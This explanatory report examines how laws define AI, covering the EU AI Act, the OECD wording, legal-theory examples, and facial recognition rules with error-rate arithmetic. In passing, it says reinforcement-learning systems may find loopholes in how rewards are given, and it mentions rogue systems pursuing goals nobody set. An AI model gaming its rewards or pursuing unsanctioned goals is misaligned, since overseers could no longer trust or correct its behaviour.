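# How AI is defined for regulation: present-day applications, transformative AI, and what each definition makes lawmakers decide

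## What does a definition of AI do in a law or policy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do things people associate with intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or playing chess. Governments have begun to regulate AI, as the European Union did with its AI Act of 2024, and every such law needs to state what it covers. One approach is to name uses of AI that already exist, such as facial recognition, autonomous weapons, surveillance and the recommender systems on social media. Another is to anticipate transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines this roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The two approaches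 cover different products and companies and call for action at different times, so lawmakers decide much of the policy when they choose a definition.

### Model, system and application

To build a product that matches faces, a company might gather millions of photographs and use them to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that the training process adjusts. The trained network can turn any photograph of a face into a short string of numbers, and two pictures of the same person produce strings that are close together. This trained network is the AI model. It can't identify anyone until someone adds a camera feed, a database of known faces, a setting for how close two strings must be to count as a match, and a screen where an officer sees the result. The model and these other parts together form an AI system.

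Scanning a crowd for wanted people and checking staff at an office door are different applications of the system, though the model inside may be identical. The organisation that trains the model is the developer, and the police force that uses the system is the deployer. Often another company buys the model from the developer and builds the product. The AI Act calls a company that puts a system on the market under its own name a "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which carries the Act's definitions, defines "deployer" in much the same way as this report but excludes people who use AI privately.

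The line between model and system is less clear in law than this suggests. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". They propose a fairly clear distinction for today's neural networks. A model is the trained numbers plus the architecture, which specifies how those numbers combine to produce a result. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from the world and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that holds the parts together. So the database of known faces belongs to the system, because nobody trained it, while the training photographs count with the model, because they shaped its numbers.

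Companies have reasons to argue about what counts as part of an AI system. Clearview AI, an American firm, built a face-matching system from as many as three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, the company replied that its algorithm and its database were separate components and that the algorithm was neutral. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to privacy law, so the definition probably wasn't decisive, though it gave the company an argument. The boundary between model and system mattered more in a Chinese case, in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because parts they had added at the system level had led the model to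 produce the material.

Newer products fit the scheme reasonably well. The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents, a loose term for software that carries out tasks in several steps. Under European Commission guidance, an agent typically counts as an AI system because it contains a model and has some form of interface.

### Scope, trigger and the vehicle in the park

Scope is the set of things, people and acts that a law applies to. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides it into what the law regulates, whom, where and when. Article 2 of the AI Act sets that law's scope. In the July 2026 version, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world that puts an AI system on the EU market, and to a foreign deployer if people in the EU use the system's output. It excludes systems that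 serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore doesn't cover a face-matching system used only by the army, but would cover the same system if the police used it.

A trigger is the testable condition that brings a particular case within a rule's scope. In the standard teaching example, from 1958, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The trigger is whether the object is a vehicle. A car plainly is, but Hart was less sure about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

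Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, thought the problem went beyond borderline cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck seems as clear an example of a vehicle as any, yet it is hard to believe that anyone wrote the rule against vehicles to keep it out. This is over-inclusion, where a rule's words cover a case that does not pose the problem the rule is meant to solve.

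Fuller's second example shows errors in both directions. A statute makes sleeping in a railway station an offence with a five-dollar fine, and is evidently aimed at people who use the station as a bedroom. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was asleep sitting upright at three in the morning, waiting for a late train. The other had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the statute applies to the passenger, which is over-inclusion again, but not to the man with the blanket, which is under-inclusion.

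Schauer (2008) points out in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that the station example is also the clearer of the two. The passenger was clearly asleep, so the rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, whereas it is debatable whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle.

Fuller clearly thought a judge could fine the man with the blanket and free the passenger while staying faithful to the law. If judges always did this, sloppy definitions would matter much less, because courts would fix them case by case. But Schauer cautions that the truck is a puzzle only because "vehicle" already means something before anyone asks about the rule's purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have asked whether the rule applied. Legal systems also differ in how far they let officials depart from the words to reach a sensible result, so a drafter who relies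 on courts to fix a poor definition takes a risk.

A legal term is a proxy that officials can check in place of the thing they are worried about, and the two may eventually stop matching. This happened with the Outer Space Treaty. Its drafters in the late 1960s wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. Maas (2023) uses the case in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* to illustrate what he calls governance misspecification.

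### Defining AI to build it, to study it or to regulate it

Part of the confusion over defining AI comes from people wanting the definition for different jobs. Maas, who reviewed 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, separates three purposes:

- The technological purpose is to build AI. Researchers define the field from the inside, to agree on which techniques belong to it and what it is trying to achieve.
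- The sociotechnical purpose is to study what AI does to the world. Here the definition takes in the people who make and maintain the technology, and the behaviour that grows up around it.
- The regulatory purpose is to give law a handle, something an official can take hold of.

A definition that does one of these jobs well can be useless for another. Some computer scientists define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which makes sense as a statement of what they hope to build. But Schuett, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, points out that a law for intelligent machines that used this definition would not cover a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goals, even though one would want the law to cover it.

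Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI served a purpose close to the sociotechnical one. He was explaining why a funder planned to make the risks of advanced AI a priority for 2016, and he began by asking what the largest imaginable impact of a cause might be. A rough historical comparison is good enough to answer that. He also offered a longer version, which he called "far from precise", but the imprecision mattered little because a funder that misjudges a borderline case makes a somewhat worse grant and can reconsider the next year.

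A court must decide whether a company broke the law, and the company needs to know before it acts whether it would be breaking it. In the United States, a statute violates constitutional due process if, in the Supreme Court's words from 1926, "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty, as Schuett explains. If a statute applied to AI "comparable to the industrial revolution", a developer would not know on the day of release, and probably for years afterwards, whether its system was covered. Judges in many countries also read undefined terms in their ordinary sense, so phrases such as "frontier AI" or "transformative AI" may not mean in court what specialists mean by them.

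A precise definition can also fail. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Exporters could easily check that number, but it didn't identify which computers were dangerous. As ordinary computers got faster, the government had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. According to Maas, the controls became steadily less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries and may also have hurt the domestic industry.

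### How AI policy split into near-term and long-term

Sorting AI policy by time horizon became common in the second half of the 2010s, at least among people who worried about very advanced AI. In 2017 Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out this approach in an influential piece of careers advice for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people use their careers to do good.

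In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage described short-term policy as dealing with issues society was already grappling with, such as liability for driverless cars, relatively small-scale job losses, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. Long-term policy dealt with issues that would arise, or become much larger, only once AI was much more advanced, such as geopolitical instability around human-level or superintelligent systems. He estimated that less than a tenth of all work on AI policy concerned long-term issues. Because the guide was meant to tell readers where an additional person would be most useful, this estimate made long-term work look neglected and therefore attractive. Later careers advice was similar, giving the regulation of self-driving cars as an example of work already under way and transformative AI as the subject that still lacked people.

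Brundage himself wrote that the distinction was "not very solid", because advanced AI might come sooner than many people expected. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, an 80,000 Hours podcast from June 2017, the interviewer asked him which kind of risk took up more of his time, and he replied that he tried to work on issues that span different horizons. Not everyone divided the field this way. *AI Policy Challenges* (Davey, 2018), an overview published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, puts ten problems of the "near- and far-future" in a single list, with surveillance at number five, autonomous weapons under national security at number nine, and superintelligence at number ten.

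The terms "near-term" and "long-term" were useful as labels for careers and research agendas. They are of little use to a legislator, because they refer to dates rather than to properties an inspector can look for in a product.

### What a law can attach to

Setting time horizons aside, a law can apply to a technology, a use, a model, an organisation or an outcome. The AI Act defines terms for all five, and the face-matching product is treated differently under each.

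| What the law attaches to | A defined term in the AI Act | The face-matching product |
|---|---|---|
| A technology | "AI system": a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs | Covered, along with a great many harmless products |
| A use | "Remote biometric identification system": one that identifies people, typically at a distance, without their active involvement | Covered when it scans a crowd; not when it checks that the owner of a phone is the one unlocking it |
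| A model | "General-purpose AI model": one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Not covered, because the model only compares faces |
| An organisation | "Provider" and "deployer" | The vendor is the provider, the police force the deployer |
| An outcome | "Serious incident": among other things a death, serious harm to health, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Covered only after something has gone wrong |

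These terms impose no duties; other articles of the Act do. Schuett would add capability, meaning what a system can do. In practice, capability is often used to choose among systems or models. For example, the definition of a general-purpose model largely describes abilities.

Drafters can also combine the elements. Schuett's sample clause applies to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", a method in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The clause combines a use with a technology, and each added condition narrows its scope. It would not cover a police force that used facial recognition for the same purpose but with a model trained by another method.

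## Why not simply regulate "artificial intelligence"?

A short clause applying a law to "artificial intelligence" would spare drafters from choosing between technologies, uses and models, and the legislature might not have to amend it every time a company launched a new kind of product. But someone would still have to define the term, and the people who build AI tend to define it differently from the people who write policy about it.

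### Two ideas of what AI is

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI researchers in 2019 and reviewed policy documents to compare how researchers and policymakers define AI. They sorted definitions into those that compare machines with humans and those that describe how well a system reasons or pursues its goals. The Alan Turing Institute's definition, which refers to "things that require intelligence when done by humans", is of the first kind. Google's, "computer programming that learns and adapts", is technical and doesn't mention people.

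In the first survey, 98 researchers judged whether each of six devices was based on AI. Most said yes for Apple's assistant Siri (93%), automatic licence plate readers (80%) and police software that compares booking photographs (74%). Only 11% said yes for an infrared camera, and nobody did for binoculars. They were divided on the Roomba vacuum cleaner, with 60% saying yes. So researchers mostly agreed about what was AI when given an example. Only 18 wrote their own definition, and 72% of those definitions were technical. In the second survey, 86 researchers chose from four definitions, and 65% picked a technical one.

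Krafft and colleagues also read 40 English-language policy documents from an inventory that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch maintains. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57% emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. A cruder word count gave a similar result, with "human" appearing in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' definitions.

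Krafft and colleagues argue that a definition based on human likeness fits hypothetical machines better than the ones already in use. Some of them had earlier found that city government employees did not regard license plate readers or booking-photo software as AI. An official who pictures AI as a machine that thinks like a person could exempt a surveillance system from regulation without realizing it.

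The evidence for the gap is only suggestive. Only 25 of the documents contained a definition, and the set included guidance from companies and campaign groups as well as governments, so we can infer little about statutes from it. The claim about hypothetical machines is also weaker now. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 law review article, cites an OpenAI model, announced in December 2024, that beat all but 174 people at competitive programming. A definition that compares machines with humans now covers many real products. It still doesn't obviously cover a plate reader, so the worry that it misses everyday systems remains more convincing.

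Weitzel makes a different objection to human likeness, that it measures how well a system charms people. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with a script a page and a half long, convinced many people that it was intelligent, including some who knew it was a program. A definition based on seeming human would include ELIZA and could miss a powerful system whose abilities don't resemble ours.

Technical definitions are also flawed, because they become outdated. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a definition that covered systems making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". O'Shaughnessy (2022) points out in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* that this list arguably left out systems that generate text and images. A definition that referred vaguely to human intelligence would have covered them from the start.

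### Sundials and spreadsheets

Weitzel collected 100 laws, strategies and international agreements on AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and coded every definition by hand. Thirty-two of the documents did not define AI. Of all 100, 54 mentioned autonomy or decision-making, 46 learning or adapting, 42 producing outputs, 36 some likeness to humans, and 31 inference or reasoning. Only 17 named a particular technique, such as neural networks.

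Weitzel concludes that a quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that would treat a sundial as AI. Some definitions cover any "engineered" system, which would include a sundial because people design it using astronomy. Others rely on the verb "infer". If inferring means using a model to derive new information from old, a sundial infers the hour from the angle of the sun. Requiring real understanding would exclude sundials, but Weitzel thinks it would also exclude every computer.

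A judge who reads these words in their ordinary sense is unlikely to agree. Weitzel also coded the definitions by himself, from a sample he describes as incomplete. His argument is harder to dismiss when he applies it to ordinary software. He argues that the video game Minecraft and Microsoft Word are both AI systems under the wording the EU adopted, because each works out for itself how to produce its output.

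New York City ran into this kind of problem. In 2017 its council created a task force on the city's use of "automated decision systems". At one hearing, according to O'Shaughnessy, a city agency objected that the proposed definition might include simple calculations such as spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had scaled back its goal from addressing how the city used these systems to defining which ones should be subject to oversight.

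O'Shaughnessy argues that the task force should not have simply excluded basic calculations. He cites the United Kingdom, where regulators used an algorithm to work out grades from teachers' assessments and historical data after the pandemic led the country to cancel school exams in 2020. The method was decades old and far simpler than a neural network, but it raised the familiar complaints about bias and secrecy, and senior civil servants resigned. He recommends that regulators start with a broad scope and narrow it only where they can't otherwise enforce the law or where a harm comes specifically from complex systems.

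### Schuett's requirements for a legal definition

To work out what a good definition would have to achieve, Schuett drew six requirements from EU law, American law and ordinary drafting practice.

A definition must not be over-inclusive, because EU law forbids measures that go further than their aim requires, or under-inclusive, because a law that misses its targets is ineffective. Legal certainty requires it to be precise and understandable, so that non-experts can in principle apply it. It should also be practicable, meaning that officials can apply it with little effort and information they usually have, and flexible enough to still work as technology advances. Schuett treats these last two requirements as good practice rather than binding law.

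He then scored existing definitions of AI and three alternatives. A lawmaker could name a technical approach, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and may find loopholes in how its designers award them. A lawmaker could also name an application, such as facial recognition, or a capability, such as making decisions with legal effect. To illustrate capabilities, Schuett compares a virtual assistant that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays with one that can buy things.

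| Requirement | Existing definitions of AI | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Not under-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Understandable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Practicable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Flexible | Meets | Unknown | Debatable | Meets |

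Definitions of AI do worst on the requirements Schuett considers most important. They include game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate, and they define "intelligence" using equally vague words such as "goal". He doubts that better drafting would help, because the term covers systems with very different risks. He advises lawmakers to leave "AI" out of the scope clause, decide which risk the law should reduce, and then define the approach, application or capability that causes it.

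Schuett scores all three alternatives as under-inclusive, though he says the scores are his own judgement. Combining them, as he does in his sample clause on police facial recognition, makes a law more precise and less over-inclusive, but also more under-inclusive.

Schuett's approach is also harder to apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks humans can. A list of applications is of little use for a system defined by its generality, and nobody knows which technical approach would produce one. The remaining option is to define AGI by its capabilities. Schuett doubts that anyone can define generality well enough for a statute, and suggests naming abilities that might lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, that definition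 might cover a spam filter that retrains itself on its users' corrections.

### The EU and OECD definitions, element by element

The EU ignored this advice and put "AI system" in the AI Act's scope clause. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the Article 3(1) definition into seven elements. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

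| Element of Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum computers | Almost nothing |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Can produce an output that no human has exactly specified | Devices that people work entirely by hand |
| May exhibit adaptiveness | May go on learning in use, but need not | Nothing, because it is optional |
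| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has goals that a developer wrote in, or that one can deduce from its behaviour | Very little |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Its developers used machine learning, or logic applied to encoded knowledge | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Produces something in one of these broad groups | Very little |
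| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Affects objects, or digital spaces and data | Very little |

Weitzel remarks that only a machine that did not work would fail the final element, so whether a system counts as AI depends almost entirely on the word "infers". The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, add that inference goes beyond "basic data processing". Weitzel thinks this is incoherent, because Alan Turing showed that a very simple machine, reading and changing one symbol at a time, can carry out any computation. By this reasoning, a large language model is just a large amount of basic data processing. The mathematics is right, but a law can still treat large amounts of simple processing differently from small amounts. The Act would need to give some indication of how much processing is too much to count as basic, and it does not.

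The revised OECD definition shares the core of this wording: objectives that may be explicit or implicit, inference from inputs, and the same four kinds of output. The list of outputs now includes "content", which closes the gap O'Shaughnessy noticed. The revision also removed a reference to "human-defined objectives" from the 2019 version, which Krafft and colleagues recommended to policymakers because it clearly covers plate readers.

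Weitzel objects that the old phrase excluded the systems a regulator would most want to reach, rogue systems pursuing goals that nobody gave them. He thinks the new phrase has the same defect, because he takes an implicit objective to be one that an explicit objective implies. The European Commission reads the new phrase more broadly. It says that implicit objectives can arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its surroundings, and that an observer can deduce them from the system's behavior. A rogue system would have implicit objectives in that sense, so the revision probably fixes the problem, at least in the EU.

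### A chatbot, a chess program and a credit score

A chatbot is easy to classify as AI. It composes answers that no human has specified, and its developers trained the underlying model to predict the next piece of text. The guidelines list this kind of training as a form of machine learning, and they give GPT technology, the basis of ChatGPT, as an example of a system that generates content. A chatbot qualifies whether or not it continues to learn after release.

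Whether the definition covers a chess program depends on how the program was built. A traditional program uses minimax, a method that looks ahead through possible moves, assumes that the opponent will always choose the best reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula that a programmer wrote. The Commission treats this as a "classical heuristic" and excludes it from the definition because the program does not need to learn from data. AlphaZero, which learned to play and went on to beat the previous champion program, would be covered.

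But the same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI, and minimax is a search method. They also count early medical expert systems, which apply rules that programmers took from doctors, although the recitals exclude systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the draft, found no obvious logic behind which examples were included and which were excluded.

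Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is the hard case. Suppose a bank wants to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. The method multiplies each fact about the applicant, such as income or missed payments, by a weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts *z* to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A fitting procedure, rather than a person, finds the weights that best match data on past borrowers, so the method learns from data in just the way the recitals describe.

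The guidelines nevertheless mention linear and logistic regression in a passage on systems that fall outside the definition. The Commission accepts that these systems can infer but says they don't go beyond basic data processing, and suggests that long-established use may be a sign of this. Data Protection Report expected businesses to welcome the exclusion. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the exclusion doesn't cover decisions about people. The passage concerns systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as a model that speeds up a weather simulation, and the Commission contrasts these with systems that adjust how they make decisions. On this reading, a regression used to decide who qualifies for public benefits is still an AI system.

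ICCL's reading fits the text better, and it also fits the purpose of the Act, which treats assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If the definition excluded regression, a bank could avoid the high-risk duties by using an older method to make the same decision. ICCL is also right that the age of a technique is a strange test. The British exam algorithm used old methods too, and grading exams is another of the Act's high-risk uses.

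### Why a broad definition can still work

Whether a chess program counts as an AI system makes no practical difference, because the Act imposes no duties on chess programs either way. Meeting the definition brings a system within the Act's scope, but duties arise only if the system also falls into a narrower category: a prohibited practice, a high-risk use or product, or one of a few situations that require transparency. (General-purpose models have separate rules.) The Commission expects that "the vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements. A company that offers a chatbot to the public mainly has to make clear that users are talking to a machine, but if it sells the same chatbot to employers for sifting job applications, the high-risk duties apply.

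This answers much of the case against using the term. Over-inclusion is much less of a burden when most covered products carry no duties than when all of them do. If Minecraft is an AI system, its publisher needs a lawyer to check the list of high-risk uses. Schuett recognised this in the EU's original 2021 proposal. He called "AI" an "empty shell" there because annexes listing techniques and high-risk applications set the real scope, and he thought that approach close to his own. The final Act dropped the list of techniques, so the word "infers" in its definition now determines more of the scope than the term "AI" did in the proposal.

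Wrongly excluding a system at the gateway does much more harm than wrongly including one, because an excluded system escapes every category behind the gateway. A drafter who uses a gateway should therefore make it broad and the categories precise. By that standard, the Commission's exclusions for older and simpler methods are a mistake. They make little difference to harmless systems, which carried no duties anyway, and they give a bank or an exam board grounds to argue that its system falls outside the definition.

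A gateway also leaves it unclear where a system ends. Weitzel imagines an app for hiring outdoor workers, a high-risk use, that relies on a separate weather app to estimate how many workers are needed each day. If the two apps form one "system", the makers of the weather app could have high-risk duties for a product that has nothing to do with employment. A court would probably find a way to avoid that, but the Act gives it little help.

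The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly changed the duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices, more room to process personal data when looking for bias, and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. It lists no change to the definition of an AI system, and the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, still refers to "AI systems". Legislators did narrow "safety component", a term that carries duties because it can make a system high-risk. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, the term no longer covers systems that serve only convenience, performance or general assistance.

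Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments mostly cosmetic. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027. In her view, this only postpones the problem. Her main complaint is that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and a better definition of AI would do little to change that.

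## How do laws define facial recognition and AI surveillance?

According to Schuett's scoring, a law that names an application is easier to get right than one that names AI. Facial recognition is a good test of this because legislators have been defining it since at least 2008. Most of their definitions are clear, but each covers a different part of facial recognition, and some combine two tasks with very different risks.

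### How face matching works

Face-matching software first finds a face in an image, then crops and straightens it. The model turns the result into its string of numbers, called a template and often a few hundred numbers long. Many systems compare two templates, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the two templates point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The operator sets a threshold, and the system reports a match when the score reaches it. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer wanted people but flags more strangers who resemble them, and no threshold eliminates both errors.

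Verification compares one face template with one other, as when a phone checks its owner's face. A camera system that searches for wanted people performs identification, which compares each face with everyone on a list, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false match. If a fraction *f* of comparisons between strangers produce a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a list of *N* strangers is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

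Suppose *f* is one in a million. A passport gate that makes a single comparison will almost never confuse two strangers. A search against 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of a false match. British police search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. At the same error rate, each search would return about 19 false matches, so the police need a stricter threshold, a person to check the results, or both.

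### What the definitions attach to

The table sets out four rules on face matching. All of them are narrower than the phrase "facial recognition law" suggests.

| Rule | What it attaches to | A practice just outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Data, when a private organisation holds it | A police force makes the same scan |
| San Francisco's ban (2019) | The user: city departments | A shop scans its customers |
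| The EU's ban on real-time identification | Data, purpose, place and timing together | Police run the recording through the system a week later |
| The EU's high-risk category for remote identification | Data and purpose | Police follow a suspect from camera to camera by his jacket |

The Illinois act protects "biometric identifiers", which include a "scan of hand or face geometry" but not photographs (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/10*). A second term, "biometric information", leaves out anything derived from the excluded items (JD Supra, *Is the CCPA's definition of "biometric information" broader*). Facebook and Google argued that the act didn't cover a template made from an uploaded photograph, because the template derives from a photograph. Federal judges rejected the argument, reasoning that a scan of face geometry is an identifier however a company obtains it. Facebook later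 settled its case for $650 million. If the judges had accepted the argument, the act would not have covered most commercial face matching, since nearly all of it starts from a picture.

According to The IT Law Wiki, the act applies to private entities "regardless of the purpose or intended use". It therefore treats verification and identification alike. The same written consent requirement applies to an employer whose time clock reads staff fingerprints and to a company that builds a search engine for faces. This looks over-inclusive if the aim is to prevent mass surveillance, but makes more sense if the aim is to give people control over data they can never change.

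San Francisco's ordinance also covered both tasks. It banned city departments from using any automated process that helps to identify *or verify* a person by their face. Officials then realised that many city employees carried iPhones, which unlock by verifying a face. Within months the city had to amend the ordinance so that staff could keep their phones.

### Remote, real-time and after the event

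The EU avoided the iPhone problem by defining identification and verification separately in the AI Act. The European Commission's *Recital 17* justifies excluding verification on the ground that it probably has only a minor effect on rights compared with systems that can process many people's faces without their involvement.

The remaining term, "remote biometric identification", has a gap because it applies only when people have no "active involvement". Two British police forces give officers a phone app that photographs someone in the street and searches custody images for a match. The person knows about the photograph and may be standing still for it. A force in the EU could argue that this is active involvement, although the app does the kind of one-to-many search that worried the drafters.

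The Act then divides remote identification systems by timing. In a real-time system, capture, comparison and identification all happen "without a significant delay". All other systems are "post" systems. *Recital 17* explains that the definition of real-time includes short delays so that the police can't avoid the rule by waiting a few minutes, but it doesn't say how long a delay must be to count as significant.

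The Act generally bans law enforcement from using real-time systems in publicly accessible places. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 for a complete ban. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* describes the exceptions that negotiators accepted that December: searching for victims of abduction and trafficking, preventing terrorism, and finding people suspected of serious crimes. The final text also covers missing people and imminent threats to life. Police can use an exception only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

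The ban also doesn't apply fully in every EU country. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban rests on the EU's powers over data protection, whereas most of the Act's other prohibitions rest on its powers over the internal market. The ban doesn't bind Denmark, which has an opt-out in this field, and it binds Ireland only in part.

After-the-event systems are legal but high-risk. The high-risk rules require police to target each search at a specific person suspected or convicted of a crime, and to get authorisation for it. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for biometrics to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, police use of after-the-event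 face matching is regulated mainly by data protection law.

Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), an issue of a daily surveillance newsletter, reported in October that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. If the police match faces days after a riot, the ban does not apply, however many people the cameras filmed.

A distinction based on timing makes sense for the risk of mistaken stops, because a live alert can send an officer after the wrong person within seconds, with little time for anyone to check it. It does much less for people who fear that the state will record who attended a demonstration, because the state can learn that just as well the following week. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable" in its *Submission to Home Office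 consultation on a new legal framework*, and that criticism is fair when applied to tracking.

The Act bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV, which is close to what Clearview AI does. The ban covers only "facial images", so it would not apply to a company that collected voices in the same way.

### A hundred thousand faces

Suppose the police scan 100,000 people in a shopping street. Five of them are on the watchlist, and the system detects 80% of listed people. It also raises one false alert for every 10,000 faces.

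| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4 | 10 |
| No alert | 1 | 99,985 |

The system was right about 99.989% of the people it scanned, and a vendor could truthfully say so. But 10 of its 14 alerts were wrong, so an officer who acts on an alert has a 29% chance of stopping the right person. If only one listed person had walked down the street, the expected number of correct alerts would fall to 0.8 while the false ones stayed at 10, and that chance would drop to about 7%. A legal limit on "the error rate" therefore means little unless lawmakers specify whether to count errors per face or per alert.

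A similar dispute has arisen in Australia, where police in Western Australia finished a five-month trial at the end of October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, gives police figures of 1,380,882 faces, 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. The police divided nine by the number of faces to get an error rate of 0.00065%, a calculation that Civil Liberties Australia disputes. The alerts also led officers to 146 registered sex offenders, so at least 146 alerts were correct and no more than about 6% were wrong. That 6% gives a very different impression from 0.00065%, although this system is still much better than the one in the example.

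Results vary a lot from place to place. In Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month pilot that led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is roughly 37 arrests per 100,000 faces, compared with about nine in Western Australia. Railway police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026), *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

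All of these are police figures from operations. Independent tests are better evidence on bias, because testers know who is in each picture. In the newest British test, the National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, examined the Cognitec software that police use to search custody photographs after an event. Quinn, a journalist at the technology site Digit, reported the false positive rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. It was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among people not in the database, a search for a Black person was therefore nearly 140 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white person.

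The size of the gap depends partly on the threshold. MCTD, a research centre at Cambridge, reports that in an earlier test of live systems by the same laboratory, published in 2023, false positives did not vary significantly by race, age or gender at a threshold of 0.6 or above. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that errors rose at 0.58 and 0.56, and that Black people were disproportionately affected. Police forces know that the threshold matters. Liberty Investigates found that they had successfully lobbied against a change that reduced bias in custody-photo searches, because it gave them fewer potential suspects. None of the definitions in the table mentions a threshold, so a deployer could change how many innocent people its system flags, and which ones, without changing the system's legal category.

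Error rates don't measure how scanning affects the 99,985 people whom the system correctly ignored. If a shop did the scanning, Illinois would require written consent from each of them, which nobody could collect on a busy street. Police forces point instead to deletion. In Western Australia, the system immediately pixelated and deleted the faces of people not on its list. Deletion prevents later misuse, but it isn't consent, and lawmakers who regulate data still have to decide whether the law covers a template that exists for a second.

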